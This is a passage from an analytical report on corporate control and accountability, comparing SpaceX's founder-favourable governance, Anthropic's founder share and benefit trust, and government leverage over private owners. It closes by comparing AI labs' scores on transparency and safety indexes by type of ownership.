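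SpaceX also limits derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Only investors with at least 3% of the stock can bring one. Occhino reports that the company's value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, which would put a 3% stake at about $60 billion. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees and one of the largest in the country, would have to put about a tenth of its assets into SpaceX to qualify. Even to put a proposal to a shareholder vote, an investor needs $1 million of stock or a 3% stake, according to Particle News.

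These terms would have prevented the best-known legal challenge to Musk. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, in a case brought by a shareholder with nine shares. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas the following month. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay in December 2025, but the suit had forced Musk to justify the package in open court for years, which no small shareholder of SpaceX could make him do.

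### The pension funds' letter

CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, who help oversee public pension money, wrote to SpaceX on 13 May 2026. They warned that it would have the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. They objected to the unequal votes, the rule on removing Musk, the controlled-company exemptions and the compulsory arbitration. They also objected to Musk being chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman at once. Fortune quotes them as calling the combination an "insulation of accountability" that no other large American company had.

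SpaceX listed a month later with all of these terms in place. The funds had a good argument but little bargaining power, because plenty of other people wanted the shares. Many pension funds also track a stock index, so they have to buy whatever it includes.

Musk has fewer votes at Tesla, but shareholders have struggled to restrain him there too. In November 2025 they voted on a non-binding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI, which Musk controlled. About 1.06 billion shares supported it, 916 million opposed it and 473 million abstained. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43%. Tesla disclosed its $2 billion investment two months later. The directors could fairly say that more shares had voted for the idea than against it, but they had put the proposal to a vote and then invested even though it officially failed.

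A possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX has since created a bigger conflict of interest. Musk said in October 2026 that each company had formed a committee of independent directors to consider it, and that he could not take part because he was on both sides. SpaceX's committee is supposed to protect the outside shareholders, but its members sit on a board that Musk chooses.

### The plan Zuckerberg abandoned

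A lawsuit can restrain a founder when the bylaws allow one, as happened at Facebook (now Meta). Zuckerberg and his wife had promised to give away 99% of their shares, which would eventually have cost him control. In 2016 the company planned to issue nonvoting stock so that he could give away his wealth and keep his voting majority. Shareholders brought a class action, and their court papers showed that Marc Andreessen, a director negotiating on the outside shareholders' behalf, had been texting Zuckerberg advice during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, a few days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

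This was a court defeat for a founder with a majority of the votes, but it left his existing control intact. According to a headline in Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta more recently created another class of stock after Zuckerberg told its directors that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions. Directors who could easily replace their chief executive would have had less reason to accommodate him.

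A founder's votes also hide how unhappy the other shareholders are. If Zuckerberg uses his 60% to oppose a proposal that 80% of the other votes support, the published result is only 32% in favour. Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026) reports that pension funds and other large investors set up a group in June 2026 to write guidance on publishing the outside shareholders' votes separately. Separate figures would embarrass some boards but would not change any results.

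### Anthropic's two kinds of control

Anthropic's founders now have roughly what Zuckerberg wanted in 2016. Together they owned about a tenth of the company before the listing, and giving away 80% of that, as they have pledged, would leave them about 2%. If they had chosen shares with ten votes each, that 2% would have given them only 17% of the votes.

Their single controlling share, called Class F, solves this problem. It belongs to a company owned by the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however much stock Anthropic issues. The founders also vote their ordinary shares, so their total is a little higher for now. Unlike Facebook, Anthropic arranged this before it listed. It asked its existing shareholders for approval, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and everyone who bought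 shares in November could read the terms first.

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. One of those four appointments also needs approval from outside the trust, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own.

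The trust has places for five trustees, and four were serving when Anthropic listed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees are distinguished, but none made a career in AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

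The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Rockefeller's foundation also let trustees choose their successors, but Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew for each other without limit. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but also one who often disagrees with the others. The founders helped select the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

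The trust has not always used its power. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so for about five months in the run-up to the listing, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three. Nothing suggests that the trustees left the seat empty on purpose, but they would presumably have filled it sooner if they had regarded their majority as a vital safeguard.

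### Changing the arrangement

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The details stayed private for years. The charter in force in September 2026 let the trust's special share become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented. But loops noted that the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished, and so was a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

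Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees vote on a few such matters through a separate class of stock, which excludes the founders and has no financial value. This gives them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, when they defeated the board by threatening to leave. The trust could probably survive angering the founders alone, but it might not survive angering the staff as well. Its survival could therefore depend on whether employees whose savings are in Anthropic stock would support it after it had cost them money.

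The founders' power can also expire. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. With only three founders left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would then be the strongest power in the company.

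### Who could stop a model

The trust cannot simply forbid the release of a dangerous model. A Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. Any such power must run mainly through the directors. If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees would have to:

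1. learn about the danger in time, from the company or from one of their directors;
2. persuade the directors they had appointed to put the matter to the board and vote to halt the release;
3. replace the directors who refused, and hope that the new ones acted before the release.

The last step could take weeks, but a lab can release a model within days. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance warning of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and that warning would have helped with the first step. Frazier has seen no explicit rule requiring the executives to leave release decisions to the board, but OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

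Shareholders could also sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its public purpose. They would need to hold $2 million of its stock, which is far easier than finding $60 billion of SpaceX shares. Winning would be hard, since the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made. A suit filed after a release would also come too late to prevent the harm.

### Protecting a mission, or only its owner

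Twitter's sale illustrates the case for founder control. The company had one class of shares, each with one vote. In 2022 Musk offered $44 billion, well above the market price, and the shareholders voted to sell. Within days of taking over, he dismissed about half of the staff, including many content moderators. If Anthropic had ordinary shares, a buyer who thought its safety work was a waste of money could take over and dismiss the people doing it. The founders' extra votes are meant to insulate them from that kind of outside pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

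But the same votes would protect a founder who abandoned the mission. In *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, Sulaeman (2026) criticises SpaceX for powering its AI data centres with fossil fuels, which burdens the people who live nearby, while giving its shareholders almost no power to object.

Even with more votes, shareholders might not have objected. Building data centres faster might make them richer, and most of them don't live near one. Giving investors more power could easily make an AI lab less careful. Large pension funds are a partial exception, because they own a piece of nearly every company and would lose heavily if one lab caused a disaster. But they are a minority of investors, and so far their letters have mostly been about their rights as shareholders.

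Jay Ritter's data are the best evidence that unequal votes don't hurt investors much. Technology companies with unequal votes beat similar companies over their first three years. Investors seem to have accepted the structure, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg. The advantage may fade, though. The finance scholars Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes start out more highly valued than comparable ones but lose that premium after roughly six to nine years.

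All of this research measures returns, not safety. A lab could double its investors' money while endangering the public, and another could lag behind the market because it was more cautious.

### How founders with the votes have lost

Investors have sometimes forced out a founder who held most of the votes. In 2017, after a series of scandals at Uber, several large investors demanded that Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive. He did, although he and his allies controlled the voting shares. WeWork, an office rental company, tried to go public in 2019, when its founder, Adam Neumann, had twenty votes a share. Investors disliked the losses and the governance and wouldn't pay close to the price he wanted. He cut his votes to ten a share, then to three, and stepped down. Neither man had lost a shareholder vote, but both companies needed the investors' money or support.

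This leverage is greatest just before a company raises money and shrinks once it has the cash. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, so it can ignore the pension funds for some time. Anthropic estimates that it kept about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale, which carry no vote on general matters.

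Anthropic will still need its suppliers' cooperation. Zinner puts its spending commitments at about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Five of the seven private buyers already sell it chips or computing power, directly or through partners, and its suppliers' contracts set out what happens if it misses a payment. Suppliers could stop Anthropic faster than its shareholders could, although nobody has shown that any supplier has used this power to influence how the lab is run. They would also be ill-suited to overseeing safety, because they want to sell more computing power.

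### When a founder dies or changes course

Howard Hughes's death opened his medical institute to reform because he was its only trustee and left the post vacant. Someone inherits a founder's shares, so his death leaves no such vacancy. At SpaceX, only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive ten-vote shares, which become ordinary shares if they pass to anyone else. Musk's heirs could therefore control a frontier AI lab even if they had never run an organization. Facebook warned investors in 2012 that if Zuckerberg died while in control, his power could pass to a successor he had named.

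Anthropic's arrangement handles this better. The death of one founder would change little, and the Class F share cannot stay in a family for generations, because it ends when too few of the original seven founders remain. The founders might still change their minds together, as people who have worked closely for years often do.

A living founder can change course very quickly. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, was the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Many people who worry about AI safety preferred the later position, but outside developers had built products relying on the earlier one, and their only assurance that it would last was Zuckerberg's opinion.

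The evidence favours the bargaining view of who can overrule a founder with voting control, although Facebook's retreat before a trial supports the public-law view. But the investors who prevailed were protecting their money, and nobody has yet used the same leverage to make an AI lab safer. Anthropic's trust could still vindicate the owner-control view if its directors outvoted the founders on a decision with a lot of money at stake, such as releasing a new model, and the staff let the decision stand. It would also be informative if the SpaceX directors considering the Tesla merger rejected terms that Musk wanted and kept their seats.

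## When the government depends on the private owner

Anthropic's suppliers have power over it because it cannot do without them, and a government can lose power over a private owner for the same reason. The three views disagree about how much power a state keeps once it depends on such an owner. On the owner-control view, the state keeps enough, because a committed owner wants the country to succeed and interference would mostly slow the work. Supporters of public law think the state stays in charge as long as it passes laws and enforces them. On the bargaining view, officials get their way only while they have something to trade and another supplier to buy from.

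### Loomis and wartime radar

Alfred Loomis made a fortune financing electric utilities, sold out just before the crash of 1929 and then spent much of his time on physics. By the summer of 1940, he and a group from MIT were testing a radar set in a van near his mansion in Tuxedo Park. The set used microwaves, whose short wavelength lets a small aerial pick out a small target, so one might eventually fit inside an aeroplane. But no American device could produce microwaves strong enough to detect anything far away.

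That June, President Roosevelt had set up a committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons, and Loomis became head of its microwave section. In September a British delegation brought over the cavity magnetron and explained it to Loomis at his mansion. It produced roughly a thousand times as much microwave power as the best American equivalent. Loomis and his colleagues soon agreed that the work needed a large central laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory opened at MIT that autumn with government money, and Loomis closed his own laboratory and sent its equipment to MIT.

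The new laboratory grew from about thirty people to nearly 4,000, and its contracts totaled $106.8 million. Loomis could not have paid for work on that scale, but he was able to start it before the government was ready.

He and the state agreed so easily because both wanted to defeat Germany and he had no radar to sell. The government could also offer him things that money couldn't buy, including a British military secret and the pick of the country's physicists. He kept his influence, since he went on chairing the committee that oversaw the laboratory and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was his cousin.

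Supporters of owner control can fairly cite Loomis as an owner who served the public without any law requiring it. But he and the government never seriously disagreed, so we don't know what would have happened if they had. The handover also ended the country's dependence on his property within months. When the war ended, the government closed the laboratory, which had no private owner who could object.

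### How NASA got its safety terms

NASA, by contrast, left SpaceX's facilities in private hands. It began paying the company in 2006, before SpaceX had reached orbit. In December 2008, when by Musk's account the company was nearly out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station. In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts, SpaceX for $2.6 billion and Boeing for $4.2 billion.

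The crew contracts contained safety terms that no law required. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches, but since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from making rules to protect the people on board. NASA wrote its own rules for its own astronauts. It wanted the chance of losing a crew to be no worse than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. A spacecraft that only just met this standard would still carry a noticeable risk over a long programme:

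chance of losing at least one crew in 20 missions = 1 − (1 − 1/270)²⁰ ≈ 7%

NASA could hardly test such a figure by flying people and counting accidents, so it relied on design analysis and trials. It asked SpaceX to fly the final version of its rocket seven times before any astronaut boarded one. In April 2019 a capsule exploded during a ground test. Investigators traced the explosion to a leaking valve, and SpaceX changed the design. The first astronauts flew in May 2020, about three years later than planned.

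NASA could wait because it was still buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, eventually for around $90 million each. SpaceX had agreed to a fixed price, so it could not simply bill NASA for the delay.

The FAA had less leverage over SpaceX than NASA did. In 2024 it proposed to fine the company $633,009, partly for using a control room and a fuel depot that the agency had not approved in two launches the year before. The fine was less than 1% of the advertised price of a single launch, and Musk threatened to sue. NASA could withhold the certificate SpaceX needed to start regular crew flights, which was worth much more to the company than the fine.

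NASA has since lost much of this freedom. Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble on its first flight with astronauts in 2024, and NASA brought it back empty. The two astronauts came home with SpaceX the following March. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel, and Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning its capsule. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that they could not do without most of them.

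So neither the president nor Musk could easily end the sales. The existing safety terms stayed in force through the quarrel because NASA had secured them before it came to rely on the capsule. NASA would find it much harder to impose a costly new term.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate and direct drones. SpaceX provided much of the service for free, although governments and charities paid for many of the terminals.

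That September, Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive boats steered through Starlink. The service didn't work there. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend it and he refused, later explaining that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut around Kherson during a Ukrainian advance that same September. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

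Musk may well have been right about Sevastopol. He feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, and the American government also worried about escalation. But how far to help a country at war is normally a question for elected governments, and neither Ukraine nor the United States had a contract that entitled it to coverage in Crimea. The Pentagon began buying Starlink for Ukraine in June 2023. A few months later Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, said the armed forces would need assurances that any commercial system they relied on in operations would be available.

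The same man controlled SpaceX in both cases. He accepted years of NASA's reviews because a large contract depended on them, and he decided alone over Crimea because the users had the service largely as a favour. A defender of owner control would reply that the service arrived in hours, while a procurement office might have taken months, and Ukraine was certainly better off with an unreliable patron than with none. That seems a good reason to accept such a gift in an emergency, but it is a poor reason to leave the arrangement without a contract for over a year.

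### xAI's gas turbines

xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and ran it partly on gas turbines that it had brought in on trailers. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there the following spring. The county later gave the company a permit for 15. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI installed dozens more just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

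The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026 with the help of environmental lawyers. It says xAI needed a Clean Air Act permit and never got one, and that the turbines endanger people in nearby homes, schools and churches. Each year, the turbines allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. SpaceX's bylaws make it hard for shareholders to sue the company, but they don't apply to neighbours, and the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when officials have not acted.

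Officials here had decided not to act. Mississippi said that the turbines needed no permit, and on 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Daly and Condon (2026), in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, report that the department called the data centre "critical to the economy" and to the military. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, argued that enforcing federal law is ultimately the job of the executive, not of "private interest groups".

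The case has since gone mostly against the company and the government:

- In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit just by objecting, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains.
- On 23 October the government filed a formal claim against the NAACP. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), it asked the judge to declare that the suit cannot continue without the government's consent, since the Constitution gives enforcement to the executive.
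- On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that citizen suits do not violate the Constitution.

xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and told it that the military relies on Grok, xAI's model, to choose targets. The suit is going ahead for now. No court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether it must switch anything off.

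The national-security argument is weaker than it looks. Even if the armed forces need Grok, it doesn't follow that they need it to run on turbines without permits, because a permit would usually let the turbines operate with better pollution controls. xAI could answer that the military can't wait for permits, which take a long time, but a judge can consider that when deciding what the company must do and by when. If the government could stop the suit, nobody would weigh the military's need against the health of people in Southaven.

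It is hard to say how much the government's dependence on xAI explains its position. Musk gave more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor, as Daly and Condon point out, and the administration has loosened environmental rules for many other businesses. The administration might have taken xAI's side even if the military had never used Grok. But the dependence gave the department a respectable argument in court, and xAI has made the same one.

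*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from the environmental law group Earthjustice, calls citizen suits a backstop for when regulators fail. That backstop has worked so far because neither the neighbours nor the judge needs anything from xAI.

### A million satellites

SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit and run them on sunlight, which might eventually spare other towns the same problem. On 30 January 2026, it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as these data centres. SpaceX (2026) told the commission that they would meet the demand for AI computing with far less environmental harm than building on the ground.

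Astronomers objected that the satellites would reflect sunlight into their telescopes. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, calculated the effect on a camera on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which belongs to the European Southern Observatory (ESO). He assumed that each satellite's trail would spoil a strip 5 arcseconds wide across an image 360 arcseconds wide. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Early in the night, a five-minute exposure would catch about 4.3 trails if the telescope pointed straight up, or 11.5 if it pointed low in the sky towards the Sun. The share of the image lost would be:

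- straight up: 4.3 × 5 ÷ 360 ≈ 6%
- low in the sky: 11.5 × 5 ÷ 360 ≈ 16%

Losses would reach 28% at worst, and some loss would continue for most of the night. With about 65,000 satellites instead of a million, the loss would be well under 1%. Hainaut recommends keeping the total across all companies below about 100,000.

The Rubin Observatory, the public telescope that thrived by photographing the whole sky, has a different problem with bright satellites. Its camera can cope with faint ones, but a bright one ruins much more of the image than the strip its trail covers. Hainaut estimates that Rubin would lose about 1% of an image taken straight up if the satellites were as faint as astronomers recommend, and 39% if they were two and a half times brighter. A separate study, *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026), used 32 million observations from 2025 and similarly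 concluded that a million satellites might compromise nearly all wide-field images for several hours a night.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the commission considered effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society protested that no other licensing agency can take these effects into account. ESO responded that the project would change the night sky for everyone on Earth, and its director general, Andreas Kaufer, called for international bodies to assess such plans. The sixteen European countries that pay for most of ESO's work have no say in an American radio licence.

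Here the FCC missed a chance to bargain. SpaceX badly wanted the licence, and a limit on brightness would have protected Rubin, which American taxpayers mostly paid for. When the FCC approved 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022, it required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation to reduce the harm to astronomy, so it had a precedent for doing more. A brightness limit would have helped ESO less, because the main problem for its camera is the number of satellites.

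The damage is not certain. SpaceX needs to launch only one satellite by November 2033 and a tenth of the total by 2035, and it may never build most of them. But the company that sells the computing now largely decides whether it is worth the lost astronomy. Astronomers who lost time to the owners of Palomar could use another telescope, but changing telescopes would not get them away from the satellites.

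### The order against Anthropic

The government can be much tougher with an AI company than it has been with SpaceX. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. By contrast, the Justice Department went to court on xAI's behalf on 15 June.

Anthropic could not easily resist. It took in an average of about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, so losing even part of that for 19 days was expensive, and its customers could move to OpenAI or Google. The government could also buy models from other companies, so it could stop Anthropic's best products for a while without running short of AI itself.

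Supporters of public law may be disappointed by the result. Export controls are law, and they worked within days, but Congress wrote them to control what leaves the country, not to decide which models are safe to release. Ideally, a rule on model safety would exist before officials enforce it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a system that works like licensing, although the president's order says it is not.

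That order, also from June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that AI companies would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might not treat it that way, and OpenAI did limit the first release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works.

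So the government has shown that it can stop a frontier lab, but outsiders can't check whether it stops the right ones. When the standard is secret, officials can easily be strict with a company they dislike and lenient with one they need. The contrast between Anthropic and xAI doesn't prove that this happened, because the two cases involved different laws and different risks, but a public standard would make it much easier for outsiders to tell whether it did.

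### The White House accord

The government tried persuasion. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

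The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | Each company has promised to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
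| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is complying |

The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep every auditing promise in the table without anyone having checked a model. The standards due in January are also internal, and OceanGate lost its submersible despite having a good safety manual.

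Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment. She asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from strict accreditation rules, but the question is sensible. Classification societies were useful to submersible owners because insurers and customers cared who had certified a vessel. An AI lab currently loses nothing by hiring an undemanding auditor.

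The government could change that without a new law by acting as a customer. It could announce that from a date in 2027 it will buy models only from companies that have passed an audit by a firm and to a standard it accepts. NASA did much the same with its astronauts' safety. The accord at least gives officials a list of things to ask for and leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

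### When buying helps and when needing hurts

NASA depended on SpaceX, as did Ukraine and its allies through Starlink, but only NASA got its way. It set its terms while it could still fly with someone else, and it paid as the company met them. Ukraine and its allies started negotiating after they already had the service. By then, refusing Musk's terms would have meant sending soldiers into battle without communications.

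A buyer also protects mainly what it cares about. NASA would have had to explain the deaths of its own astronauts, so it pressed SpaceX hard to prevent them. The armed forces that use Grok aren't exposed to the air pollution in Southaven, and the FCC has no telescopes for satellites to interfere with. Even a government with plenty of suppliers might not use any of its bargaining power to protect neighbours or astronomers, and once it needs the owner, it has a reason to side with the owner against them.

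Anthropic's case shows, however, that a state can overrule an owner very quickly when several companies sell roughly the same thing, which is so far true of frontier AI but not of rockets. That would change if one lab pulled well ahead or if the armed forces built their systems around a single model. Public AI computing would help only if it could run a model good enough to replace the private one for at least a few months, as Soyuz did for the space station.

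The evidence therefore favours the bargaining view on how a state keeps leverage over an owner it relies on. The public-law view better explains how to protect everyone else, because the only real check on xAI's turbines has come from a statute that lets outsiders sue and a judge willing to apply it. Loomis, the best example in favour of owner control, gave up his laboratory.

We could learn much more from the Southaven case. If Judge Brown finds that xAI broke the law and orders it to cut the pollution, and the military keeps using Grok without interruption, the claim that enforcement endangers national security will look much weaker. If a higher court lets the government end the suit, people harmed by a company the government needs will have lost their best protection. The accord offers an earlier test in January, when some company may well have missed a deadline or hired an auditor that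 nobody respects. The government would then have to decide whether to keep buying from that company.

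## Does ownership predict how AI labs behave?

If labs with one kind of owner reliably behaved worse than the rest, a government could watch those labs most closely. Supporters of owner control expect labs where a committed founder can overrule everyone else to behave at least as well as other labs. Supporters of public law think the form of ownership matters less than whether a law applies to the lab. On the bargaining view, labs behave well when they need the goodwill of customers, investors or officials, so labs whose owners need little from anyone should behave worst.

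xAI, Meta and DeepSeek are each dominated by one person, while no single person controls Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Two public indexes cover all six labs.

### What the indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on what they disclose about themselves and their flagship models. Of its 100 yes-or-no questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. One is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run took, and another is whether it names the outsiders who tested the model before release. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure, so a lab could score well by describing bad practices candidly.

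Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a gap of a few points between two labs means little. Google, Meta and OpenAI prepared their own submissions. The researchers prepared those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI from public documents, which may have lowered those three labs' scores.

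The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, measures safety practices more directly. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded nine companies in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

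The experts knew which company they were grading, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The institute picks the experts who set the grades, and one of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, which ranked first.

| Company | Who controls it | Transparency Index, 2025, out of 100 (change since 2024) | Safety Index, July 2026 (previous grade) |
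| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven founders and a trust | 46 (−5) | C+, 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit parent | 35 (−14) | C, 2.28 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders of a listed conglomerate | 41 (−6) | C, 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 31 (−29) | D+, 1.32 (D) |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 14 (new) | F, 0.65 (D) |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 32 (new) | F, 0.47 (D) |
| Z.ai | Founders and outside investors | Not scored | D−, 0.88 (D) |
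| Alibaba | Senior managers, who nominate most directors | 26 (new) | D−, 0.87 (D−) |
| Mistral | Founders and outside investors | 18 (−37) | F, 0.33 (new) |

Diakov's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists most of the transparency totals, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives xAI's. The 13 scores average 40.69, the same mean that Wan and colleagues report.

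### What six labs can show

Among the six labs, the three that one person dominates take the bottom three places in both indexes. That looks bad for the owner-control view, but there are 20 ways to pick three labs out of six. If ownership made no difference at all, these three would still come last with a probability of:

1 ÷ 20 = 5%

This is the most lopsided result possible with three labs on each side, so six labs can never give much stronger evidence. The two indexes cover many of the same practices, so they don't count as separate tests.

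The pattern also weakens when we add more companies. In the Safety Index's full list of nine, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek rank fourth, seventh and eighth. Three companies picked at random would have an average rank that low about one time in five. Mistral, which ranks last, has no dominant owner.

The Transparency Index includes a fourth company that one person dominates, Midjourney, an image-generation company its founder built without outside investors. These four average 23 points and the other nine average 49. But three of the nine, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and they scored 95, 72 and 66. Without them, the remaining six average 34, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 11. What a company sells seems to explain more of the gap than who owns it.

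Several other differences between the labs get in the way:

- **Age:** xAI and DeepSeek both date from 2023 and have had less time to build up safety teams. Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013, though, and still does poorly.
- **Country:** DeepSeek answers to Chinese regulators, who rely less than Western ones on companies publishing documents. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese rules to reduce this bias.
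- **Product:** Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts its replies on a social network, so its failures are public in a way that a private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT isn't.
- **Staff:** people who worry about AI safety tend to join labs that share their concern. Founders of that sort are also more likely to set up a trust, so the trust may be a symptom of their attitude more than a cause of the lab's behaviour.
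- **Legal duties:** a listed company must publish audited accounts and describe its risks. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, argues that labs of a certain size should have to do so even if they never list.

Another problem with the Safety Index is that ownership is part of the grade. One indicator covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and the experts had an evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), on matters such as OpenAI's restructuring. This was bound to help Anthropic. Excluding the whole governance area and converting the other letter grades back into numbers gives roughly 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta, 0.5 for xAI and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The order stays the same, so the ranking isn't a product of the circularity.

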